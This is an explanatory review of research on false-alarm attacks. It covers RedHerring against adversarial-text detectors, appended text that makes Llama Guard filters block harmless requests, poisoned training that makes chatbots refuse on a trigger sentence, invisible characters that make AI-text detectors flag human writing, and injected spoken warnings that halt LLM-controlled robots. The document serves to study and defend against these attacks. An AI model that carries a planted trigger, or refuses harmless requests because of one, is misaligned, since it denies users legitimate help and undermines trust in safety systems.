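| Classifier | Accuracy under attack: original WDR | Accuracy under attack: retrained WDR | Accuracy in the ordinary test: original WDR | Accuracy in the ordinary test: retrained WDR |
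|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 11.0% | 16.4% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| ALBERT | 2.8% | 11.6% | 55.5% | 60.1% |
| T5 | 4.0% | 12.4% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

Accuracy under attack improved by 5.4 to 8.8 points, but the retrained detector still wrongly flagged 84% to 88% of the altered reviews. Its accuracy on the ordinary test, a mix of untouched reviews and PWWS attacks, changed little.

Rusert ran the search again on the retrained detector, which is more informative than testing it on reviews altered to trigger the old one because the attack could adapt to the defence. Tramèr found that most developers of image detectors had not let attacks adapt in this way. Retraining probably made WDR less likely to flag the patterns that earlier additions had produced, and the search then found words that produced different patterns. Several rounds of retraining might work better, but Rusert reports only one.

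### Detectors and classifiers outside the test

The three detectors date from 2020 to 2023, and Rusert acknowledges that others may resist the attack better. He also doesn't report whether a text built to trigger one detector triggers the others. That matters for an attacker who can't query a site's detector and has to build the text using a different one.

RTD-Guard came out after his paper. Zhu and colleagues tested it on attack texts that had fooled BERT classifiers, so their results don't show how it handles texts that keep the right label. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA to find odd words, and ELECTRA may be good at spotting RedHerring's additions because they come from a blank-filling model like the one that supplied the swapped words in ELECTRA's training. But many additions that leave the label unchanged would not shift the classifier's confidence enough to trigger RTD-Guard, though a search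 aimed at the detector would look for the ones that did.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* leaves failed attacks out of its test data, so it offers no evidence about altered texts with correct labels either. Another candidate is the detector in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which masks words, has a language model fill the gaps, and uses the resulting changes to tell normal texts from attacked ones. RedHerring's words come from a similar model, so the detector's model might often fill in the same words, which would cause little change and perhaps few alarms.

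The ADDMU detector that Yin and colleagues built is interesting for a different reason. It runs the classifier many times, sometimes with random words masked and sometimes with random parts of the classifier switched off, and measures how unsettled the predictions become. For the masked versions X₁ to X_N, the measure is

(1/N) × Σ (1 − p_y(Xᵢ)),

where p_y is the confidence in the label that the classifier gave the full text. ADDMU caught 67.1% of ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 and 62.0% of the high-confidence ones, so it doesn't have the weakness that the confidence check introduces. Its randomness might also make a search harder to steer, because the score for the same text can vary between queries. Rusert leaves detectors that use randomness to future work. He gives the example of one that swaps random words for synonyms several times and compares the majority label with the original.

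The classifiers are older still. The most recent, T5, dates from 2019, and all are much smaller and less capable than the language models companies can now use to screen posts. More accurate classifiers should make the label condition easier to meet. The effect on the alarm condition is harder to predict, because a classifier whose confidence barely changes when one word changes would trigger fewer alarms, true or false, from detectors such as WDR or FGWS.

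## How reviewers decide which system to distrust

A false alarm discredits a detector only if the reviewer blames it for the error. Rusert expects reviewers to blame the detector when a post looks ordinary and the classifier labels it correctly, but the detector still flags it.

### What a correct label and an alarm suggest

Distrusting the detector is usually sensible when it flags a text that the classifier labels correctly. Detectors flag many ordinary posts, and the classifier labels most of those correctly, so the alarm is most likely a false positive. A false-alarm attack produces texts that look just like these false positives.

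Other explanations fit the same evidence. Somebody may have tried to flip the label and failed, in which case the detector caught a real attempt. The reviewer may have misread the text, for example by missing sarcasm, and wrongly judged the label correct. Or somebody may be triggering the detector on purpose. A reviewer who knew about false-alarm attacks might suspect this, but a single post would provide little evidence of it.

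A reviewer who had the original text might reach a different verdict. They would see that somebody had changed "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh", and the alarm would no longer look baseless. But a site seldom has the original, because the attacker edits the text before posting it.

The two programs' confidence scores could give a reviewer reason to trust either one. For four of the five altered reviews that Rusert prints, ALBERT's confidence in its label was higher than WDR's confidence that there was an attack, so a reviewer who saw the scores would have even more reason to side with the classifier. For the "somewhat heavily flawed" review, WDR's confidence was high and ALBERT's score only narrowly favored the right label, so the reviewer might be glad of the warning.

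An explanation of the alarm could also affect which system the reviewer distrusts. WDR hides one word at a time, so a site could show the reviewer which hidden word changed the classifier's output most. The reviewer might notice that "heavily" fits the sentence awkwardly, but if the word was "flawed", which any critic might use, the alarm would look as baseless as before. UAPAD couldn't identify a word, because it changes the embeddings of the whole text at once.

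### Three annotators and 120 texts

Rusert tested how reviewers react by having three people judge the same 120 texts. RedHerring had altered 40 of the texts, PWWS had altered another 40, and the remaining 40 were untouched. The reviewers saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict, but without the original text or either program's confidence. They then decided whether an attacker had modified the text.

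The instructions gave examples of attacks, such as "This movie is gr8!", and warned that the detector could make mistakes. The annotators first judged five practice texts and received an explanation of any they got wrong. Each annotator earned $20 for the full set.

| Texts | Annotators agreed with the detector | Margin of error for 40 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Altered by RedHerring | 41% | about 15 points either way |
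| Altered by PWWS | 67% | about 15 points either way |
| Untouched | 87% | about 10 points either way |

The margins come from the usual formula for a share p of n texts, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The true figure for RedHerring texts could plausibly lie between 26% and 56%. RedHerring and PWWS differ by 26 points, with a margin of about 21, so the difference is probably real but could be small. These margins account only for the choice of texts, and three other people might have answered differently.

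Rusert writes that he took the majority vote for each text, but 41% can't be a share of 40 votes, since 16 agreements would be 40% and 17 would be 42.5%. All three reported percentages do fit the 120 individual judgements, as 49 (40.8%), 80 and 104 of 120. If he counted individual judgements, the margin of error for RedHerring would be somewhat smaller, though not as small as for 120 separate texts, because three people judged each text.

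The annotators often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "attack". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The average for the three annotators was 0.31, which Rusert calls fair. If each answered "attack" for half the texts, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.31 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 66% of the texts.

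The results only partly support the expected reaction. Rusert doesn't list the detector's verdicts, but the detector presumably flagged the RedHerring and PWWS texts and passed most of the untouched ones. If so, an annotator who always dismissed an alarm when the label was right would have agreed with the detector on almost none of the RedHerring texts. The annotators agreed with it on 41% of them, so they often believed the alarm despite the correct label.

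The reviewers may have found the wording odd, or the alarm itself may have swayed them. Showing them unaltered texts with alarms would have helped to separate these explanations, because those texts would contain no added words to arouse suspicion.

The annotators also rejected about a third of the alarms on PWWS texts, where the detector was right. Some of their disagreement over RedHerring may therefore come from a general reluctance to accept alarms. The gap between 67% and 41% measures the attack's effect better than the 41% alone.

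The study didn't measure which program the annotators distrusted, and "no attack" could, as noted earlier, be a literal answer to its opening question. It also didn't test whether the texts had kept their meaning, since the annotators never saw the originals. The attacker's plan depends on trust falling as false alarms accumulate, but the study can't show whether this happened because it didn't measure trust at the beginning and end of the session.

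### What false alarms do to people's responses

Research on other warning systems gives a better idea of how people react to repeated false alarms. It distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't).

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 students followed a moving target with a joystick while pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range. The gauge was hard to read and left its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 of these failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures.

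The students knew in advance what kind of mistake their alarm made, and the screen showed them after each trial whether they had responded correctly.

| Alarm | Pressed the key after a true alarm | Pressed the key after a false alarm | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 100% | – | 0.37 s |
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |

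Students who got many false alarms still responded to nearly all the true ones, but took about four times as long to do so as those with a perfect alarm. They were even slower than students with no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge again before pressing the key. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, which suggests they no longer trusted its silence either.

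For a company, this means false alarms may take up reviewers' time long before anybody starts ignoring the detector. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the students could check any alarm by reading the gauge, and a reviewer has no similar way to check for tampering.

False alarms may not always damage trust more than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most experiments used difficult detection tasks. In one experiment it cites, both kinds of error were easy to see and reduced trust by similar amounts. An alarm next to a plainly correct label seems like an easy error to spot. Missed attacks are harder to spot on Rusert's imagined site because reviewers see only flagged posts, so they would judge the detector mainly by its false alarms.

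### Professionals who work with false alarms

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records from five control centres of 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. They found no sign of a "cry wolf" effect, in which false warnings make controllers complacent. Centres with more false warnings did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft coming too close.

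Controllers often acted before the warning sounded, so they were evidently following the traffic themselves. A reviewer who sees a post only because the detector flagged it has had no chance to judge it before the alert. The comparison also covers only five centres, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Security analysts, who work through alarms from software that monitors a company's network, have a job closer to the reviewer's. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 analysts and other security staff and interviewed 21 from seven security teams. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of alarms were false but added, "we still have to look at them".

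That 99% was an impression rather than a count, and it mixed two kinds of alarm. Analysts distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant had happened, from a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected a pattern but the cause was harmless. One customer sold furniture, and every order for a "drop table" set off an alarm because the same words can appear in an attack that deletes a database. The analyst thought the rule was poor but said it couldn't be switched off.

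Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier study they cite found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. A reviewer might see RedHerring's alarms as benign triggers too. The text is unstable in the way the detector measures, so the detector is working as designed, but the alarm is useless. A reviewer who understood this might keep the detector but still resent the extra work.

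Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had little respect for tools that didn't give a reason for an alarm. A detector that outputs only "attack" doesn't give a reason either, and few reviewers would understand its output without an explanation.

Ignoring an alarm can be damaging. In 2013, a new security tool at the retailer Target detected software that thieves had planted to steal customers' card details. One security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the second team may have been sceptical of it, but the case doesn't show that earlier false alarms were the cause.

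Professionals can also be right about an alarm without knowing what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at one European security centre had 30 minutes to review six real cases from their own systems, decide whether each was a true or false alarm, and explain why. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they correctly explained only 22 of those. In one case, 11 analysts correctly recognised a false alarm caused by software developers' ordinary activity, but only one could say why the alarm had gone off.

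This helps a false-alarm attacker, because a reviewer can correctly approve hundreds of harmless posts without noticing that somebody wrote them to trigger the detector. To discover the attack, somebody would have to ask why these posts set off the detector, and perhaps whether they came from the same accounts.

A company may also keep the detector but ignore some of its alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how measures that suppress false positives build up and persist in collections of security detection rules. For a text detector, such a measure might exempt posts that cover certain topics or contain certain phrases. An attacker could then hide real label-flipping attacks among the exempted posts.

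### When people accept or reject a program's judgement

People lose trust in a program more readily when they can see that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people reasoning questions and let them discuss five of their answers with an AI assistant. In the earlier conversations, some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

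When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, reliable assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for reliable assistants and 48% for unreliable ones, so being unreliable did not make an assistant less persuasive.

Reviewers can tell that a label is wrong by reading the text, but they get no feedback on whether the text was tampered with. A reviewer who expects the detector to catch wrong labels will soon lose trust in it. If the reviewer expects it to catch tampering instead, they may never learn whether it was right.

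People may also be reluctant to accept an accusation. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. Participants rated each statement on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the program labeled a statement a lie, their ratings averaged 19 points closer to "truth" than the program's. When it labeled a statement true, their ratings averaged only 5 points closer to "lie".

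The participants moved further from the program's score when the score was more confident, especially when it indicated a lie. This is partly an artifact of the measure, because someone who always chose the middle of the scale would also be furthest from the most confident scores. That less easily explains why participants moved further from lie verdicts than from other verdicts. Moving away from the score also reduced accuracy. People using a program that was right 89% of the time distinguished truth from lies less well than the program did alone.

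An attack alarm is a similar accusation, which may be one reason the annotators in Rusert's study rejected a third of the alarms on PWWS texts. This reluctance would help attackers, but it would also help ordinary users whose posts the detector had wrongly flagged.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's output and discount evidence against it. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, people used the labels to judge whether a post's claim was true even when some labels were wrong.

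The design of the reviewer's screen could therefore affect the attack's success. A reviewer who can dismiss an alarm with one click can easily act on their own reading of the post, but a tired reviewer who has to write a reason may leave the alarm in place. The attack then fails to discredit the detector, but the site wrongly blocks a harmless post.

### How many alarms were false already

Reviewers' trust also depends on how many alarms are already false before a false-alarm attack begins. When real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. This is known as the base-rate problem.

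Suppose a site receives 10,000 posts a day, and 100 of them are label-flipping attacks. The detector catches 90 of the attacks, but it also flags 10% of the other 9,900 posts, or 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the day's 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, are correct.

Now suppose an attacker turns 500 of the innocent posts into false-alarm texts, and the detector flags 68% of them, about the rate RedHerring achieved against FGWS on news items with ALBERT. These texts produce 340 false alarms, and the other 9,400 innocent posts produce 940. The detector still catches 90 real attacks, but these now make up only 6.6% of its 1,370 alarms.

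A reviewer would hardly notice the change in the share of alarms that are false, from about 92 in every 100 before the attack to 93 after it. The attack affects workload more clearly, because reviewers have 290 more posts to read each day.

Such a low share of correct flags is realistic for some moderation tasks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers on real tweets in several languages. Even among the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, and so wrongly flagged. These were ordinary classifiers rather than attack detectors, but their reviewers would face the same problem.

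Reviewers have more reason to trust a better detector, so false-alarm texts can reduce their trust in it by more. The table compares the detector above with one that flags only 1% of innocent posts, assuming that both still catch 90 of the 100 real attacks and flag 68% of the false-alarm texts.

| False-alarm texts per day | True alarms, 10% false positive rate | True alarms, 1% false positive rate |
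|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 40.4% |
| 500 | 6.6% | 17.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The attacker would need about 1,860 texts a day to halve the share of true alarms against the first detector, but only about 280 against the second. But the second detector may be unrealistically good, since none of the detectors Rusert tested had a false positive rate near 1%.

Adding 500 false-alarm texts a day raises the share of the better detector's alarms that are false from 52% to 83%. Air traffic controllers handled a 47% share without apparent harm, which is close to 52% but far below 83%. The same 500 texts barely change the poorer detector's record, because its reviewers already dismiss more than nine alarms in ten. Fifty texts a day would do little to discredit either detector.

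## False alarms in chatbot safety filters and AI-text detectors

A chatbot's safety filter screens users' requests and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Both can raise false alarms, but unlike an attack detector, neither checks for tampering, so the three conditions take a different form.

| Condition | Chatbot safety filter | AI-text detector |
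|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The filter blocks the request | The detector calls the text machine-written |
| Label | The chatbot would have answered properly | A person wrote the text |
| Meaning | The request is still harmless | The text reads as it did before |

In a chatbot with a safety filter, the chatbot takes the place of the classifier. AI-text detection has no separate classifier, because the label is a fact about the text's author.

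### Short additions that make a filter block harmless requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025; first version 2024), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether adding a short text could make a filter block requests it would normally accept. In their scenario, the attacker tampers with someone else's requests. Many programs insert what the user types into a template stored on the user's computer. An attacker who gains access to that template, for example through a security flaw, can add text to every request the user sends.

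The test requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The main targets were three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's freely available filter. The attacker had full access to each filter's internals. The table shows the share of harmless requests each filter blocked for each position of the added text.

| Filter | At the end | At the beginning | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
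| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |

The text added to each request averaged 34 to 56 characters. Even when the attacker could use only English words, adding about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones, and better on each new generation of the filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that the developers had paid too little attention to false positives.

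Yet Llama Guard 3 does well on harmless requests that nobody has altered. Figures in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) imply that it blocked about 1% of ordinary harmless requests and 10% of harmless requests chosen to be difficult. Another filter, WildGuard, blocked about 13% of the ordinary requests and 78% of the difficult ones. Some filters do badly even without an attacker. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma filters wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they let harmful content through.

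An attacker who could only submit requests and read the replies did less well. Llama Guard 3 then blocked 85.1% of requests with the addition at the end, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 15.5%. Additions built for Llama Guard 3 triggered Llama Guard 2 in 65.8% of cases, the original Llama Guard in 27.8% and GPT-4o in 0.7%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons step by step, but OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. The model's size or training could explain the result equally well.

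They also tried two existing defences. Both weakened the attack, but with either one in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

### How far the filter attack meets the conditions

The alarm condition clearly holds for Llama Guard, and the meaning condition probably does too, since the user is still asking the same harmless question. The added text can look strange, though. One printed example is a nonsense phrase containing recognisable pieces of words about explosives, and a person who saw it might find the block understandable. Alarming words weren't essential, since Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of requests when a list of toxic words was banned. Zhang, Xiong and Mao judged how harmless the additions seemed by computing their similarity to harmful text, which is weaker evidence than asking people.

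They didn't test the label condition, which would have required sending the altered requests to a chatbot without the filter and checking its answers. A few odd words at the end of a maths problem probably wouldn't stop a good chatbot from solving it, but they might confuse a weak one.

GPT-4o and Vicuna, an older open chatbot, had no separate filter in these tests, so an alarm means that the chatbot itself refused. Vicuna refused up to 99.9% of altered requests. A chatbot that refuses a request can't also answer it properly, so an attack can't meet both the alarm condition and the label condition. The result is closer to a label-flipping attack.

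The same is true of a second attack in the study, which corrupts a chatbot's training. After training on a small set of planted examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The fault is in the chatbot itself, so removing the filter would not fix it.

### When nobody reviews the alarm

On the website that Rusert imagines, a reviewer can approve a harmless post that has been flagged. A chatbot filter usually refuses a flagged request immediately, without human review. An attacker who wants to disrupt a business then succeeds regardless of what people think of the filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao name finance and healthcare as areas where such refusals could do serious harm.

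Any distrust develops later. Users may give up on the service after repeated refusals, or the company may loosen the filter to stop the complaints. Only loosening the filter resembles the false-alarm attacker's plan, because it lets harmful requests through again.

Users know what they meant to ask, so they can recognise a false alarm more easily than a reviewer can. But they have no correct label to check the filter's decision against, and because a blocked request never reaches the chatbot, nobody sees the answer it would have given. In the template scenario, users may also not see the added text, although anyone who opened the file could find and delete it.

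Users may also blame the chatbot for a filter's false alarm. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent a chatbot 100 harmful requests written inside pictures. With a filter that could read pictures, the system refused all 100, and the filter made 99 of those refusals. With a filter that could read only text, the system refused 91, all by the chatbot itself. The two systems looked much alike from outside. A user whose harmless request is refused likewise may not know which program refused it, and could easily conclude that the chatbot is overcautious. The company can tell, because a filter normally sends a fixed refusal message that a program can count.

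Pictures can also trigger filters. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made changes to ordinary photographs that were meant to be too small to notice, then submitted them with realistic harmless requests. Before the changes, the four filters tested blocked 0.0% to 0.4% of these requests. With full access to each filter, the researchers raised this to between 75.6% and 85.9%, but images built for one filter triggered another less than 4% of the time. Zhang, Guan and colleagues object that the low rate before the changes comes from how the test was prepared. Shi and colleagues had kept only photographs that a filter accepted, and had replaced any request that caused an alarm when paired with the unaltered photograph. This isolates the effect of the attack, but it removes the false alarms that the filters would have raised anyway. Shi and colleagues also argue that repeated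 false alarms would destroy users' trust, but they did not measure trust.

### Invisible characters in human writing

Many AI-text detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, because machine-written text tends to consist of likely words. A zero-width character takes up no space, so a reader sees the same text with or without it. But the detector's language model still processes the character, which may considerably change how predictable the text measures.

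In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections of English texts, RAID and DetectRL. They took 1,440 human texts and 720 machine-written texts from each. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. On human texts not used to set the thresholds, the average rate was 1.1% for RAID and 0.9% for DetectRL. They then altered the human and machine texts in the same ways without changing the thresholds.

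The table shows how many human-written texts some of the detectors flagged once the texts contained invisible characters. The last row comes from an additional test of Fast-DetectGPT with the larger language models that its developers recommend.

| Detector | RAID | DetectRL |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood (average predictability of the words) | 98% | 100% |
| Log-rank (a close relative) | 81% | 100% |
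| Binoculars (compares two language models) | 62% | 31% |
| Lastde (follows predictability through the text) | 10% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 2% | 1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B | 99.9% | 99% |

The four remaining detectors flagged almost none of the altered human texts from RAID. Fast-DetectGPT separated ordinary human and machine texts better with Falcon-7B than with GPT-Neo, but the Falcon-7B version wrongly flagged nearly all of the altered human texts as machine-written. As with Llama Guard 3, good performance on clean text did not predict these false alarms.

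All three conditions hold here because the wording and the author stay the same and the detector raises an alarm. They hold more clearly than for RedHerring, whose added words often change the strength of a claim.

The attack is also easy to undo. When Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters and standardised the remaining ones, the share of human texts that the log-likelihood detector flagged fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. A detector can therefore defend against this edit by cleaning its input first. No similar clean-up exists for RedHerring, because a program can't distinguish a "more" added by an attacker from one written by the author.

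For detectors without this step, a few affected texts can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, and 50 of them contain invisible characters. A detector that flags 1% of clean essays and 98% of affected ones would wrongly flag about 59 essays, 49 of them because of the invisible characters. This can happen without an attacker, because ordinary formatting can also alter a text.

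The teacher in this example acts as a reviewer but can't easily overrule the alarm, because nobody can reliably tell who wrote an essay by reading it, whereas a person can read a film review and see that "positive" is the right label. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) adds that the the meaning of "98% AI-generated" is itself unclear, since it could be the probability that a program wrote the essay or the share of the essay that looks machine-written. The student therefore suffers the consequences of the false alarm, and the detector is judged wrong only if the student can prove authorship, perhaps with earlier drafts.

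### When an edit changes who wrote the text

The effect of other edits depends on the kind of change and the detector. Look-alike letters made Lastde flag 71% of human texts and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flag 70%, while most of the other detectors flagged almost none. They can also hide machine writing. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that they made Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT miss 97.9% of machine-written texts. Synonyms are a poor way to cause false alarms, because they made human texts look more human to nearly all the detectors.

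Paraphrasing by a program raised the false alarm rate to as much as 20%, and on DetectRL, translating human texts into another language and back made the RADAR detector flag 37% of them as machine-written. It is doubtful that these edits meet the label condition, because a program chose many of the words and "machine-written" is no longer clearly wrong. As with replacing "why" with "wherefore", the edit may keep the meaning but change the true label.

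Human editing can also change a detector's score, although it doesn't raise this problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing, using 13 detectors. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave lower ones. For seven detectors, the change was large enough to matter in practice.

Unedited human writing can cause false alarms too. In an experiment described in *Who Wrote This?*, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. After an AI system helped revise the essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Newer detectors can do much better on ordinary text. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that a commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged none of 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

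### Why testing only machine text hides the problem

Researchers usually test a detector's robustness by altering machine-written texts and comparing them with unaltered human ones. This can show whether an edit helps machine text evade the detector, but not whether the same edit gets human text flagged.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If H and M are the original human and machine texts, Hₐ and Mₐ are the altered versions, and S is the detector's score, the two ways of testing are:

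- **One-sided:** AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))
- **Two-sided:** AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

On RAID, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752 on unaltered texts. After the invisible characters were inserted, its one-sided AUROC rose to 0.996, which would suggest a nearly perfect detector, but its two-sided AUROC was 0.576, little better than guessing.

In an example from Shill and Nandi, invisible characters raised the scores of both human and machine texts. On a scale where the average unaltered human text is at 0 and the average unaltered machine text is at 1, human texts rose by 2.3 and machine texts by 1.4, to averages of 2.3 and 2.4. The altered machine texts are therefore easy to tell apart from unaltered human texts but hardly differ from human texts with the same alteration.

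Across both collections, 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit appeared to improve the detector in one-sided tests, 31 of them by a statistically significant amount. None significantly improved the detector in the two-sided test, and 93 combinations made it significantly worse.

Altering only the human texts wouldn't be enough either. Shill and Nandi point out that DetectRL altered human texts but compared them with unaltered machine texts and chose a new threshold for each edit. A new threshold can offset a rise in false positives that a school with a fixed threshold would notice immediately.

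Many studies still alter only the machine-written texts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that lightly rewriting ChatGPT's answers never lowered any detector's AUROC, and interprets this as a sign that rewriting leaves extra traces of a machine. That may be right, but the human texts were not rewritten, so the results don't show whether rewriting would have made them look machine-written too. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (November 2026) also alters only machine texts and compares them with 6,000 unchanged human ones.

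The same gap affects the encouraging results for Pangram 4, which caught 99.6% of machine texts that contained invisible characters. It may ignore these characters, as a good detector should, or it may count them as a sign of machine writing. Testing it on human texts with the same characters would show which it does.

### Robots that stop when they hear a warning

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied false alarms caused by adding words that have a clear meaning. Language models controlled a simulated household robot, using a picture of the room, the current task and a transcript of nearby speech. The attacker could add a short safety phrase to the transcript, for instance by playing it through a hidden loudspeaker.

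When the robot's instructions treated audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped it in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Without an added phrase, it stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. If a stop counts as an alarm, these phrases often trigger one.

But the false "Emergency stop" fails the meaning condition, because it turns an ordinary situation into one where a sensible listener would stop. A person who heard the same words might stop too. The attacker lied to the robot rather than tricking it into misreading a harmless message, so Steinberg and Gal write that the language model "made no error". Whether the attack meets the label condition depends on whether the robot's response is judged against the actual situation or against what it heard. There was no danger, so carrying on would have done no harm, but stopping was the right response to the message.

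The models did seem to respond to what the phrases meant. Two different warnings stopped the robot more often than the same warning given twice. The rate rose from 69% to 97% for GPT-5 Nano and from 46% to 90% for Qwen3-VL. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated the different warnings as independent evidence of danger, as a person might.

A warning that contradicts the picture would better test for a real mistake, because a robot that can see a dry floor shouldn't stop for a spill. In a wider set of trials that included several defences, spill warnings stopped the robot only 2.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for overheating motor warnings. The researchers explain that a camera can't rule out an overheating motor. But it can't rule out a gas leak either, and gas leak warnings stopped the robot only 3.8% of the time, so visibility explains at most part of the difference.

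A false warning can use the same words as a true one, so telling a model to distrust audio affects how it responds to both. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut the average share of stops from 67.6% to 11.7%, but each of the four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Qwen3-VL often replied to the false warning instead of continuing its task, so the robot still lost time. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking where a warning came from, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model.

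### Which conditions are easy to check

The alarm condition is the easiest to check for both chatbot filters and AI-text detectors, because the program's output shows whether it raised an alarm. For a chatbot filter, the label condition is the hardest to check. The company can turn the filter off, send the blocked requests to the chatbot and have people judge the answers, but a user can't. People can usually judge whether a request is harmless by reading it, as long as they also see the added text.

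For an AI-text detector, the label condition is again the hardest to check, because reading a text can't establish who wrote it. Researchers avoid the problem by using texts of known origin, which a teacher seldom has. The meaning condition is unusually easy to check for invisible characters, because a program can remove them and compare the result with the original. In the October 2026 test, the two matched exactly for 97% of the texts.

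An observer can easily see whether the robot has stopped, but establishing whether to believe the added words is hard because it requires evidence from outside the transcript, such as a temperature reading from the motor.
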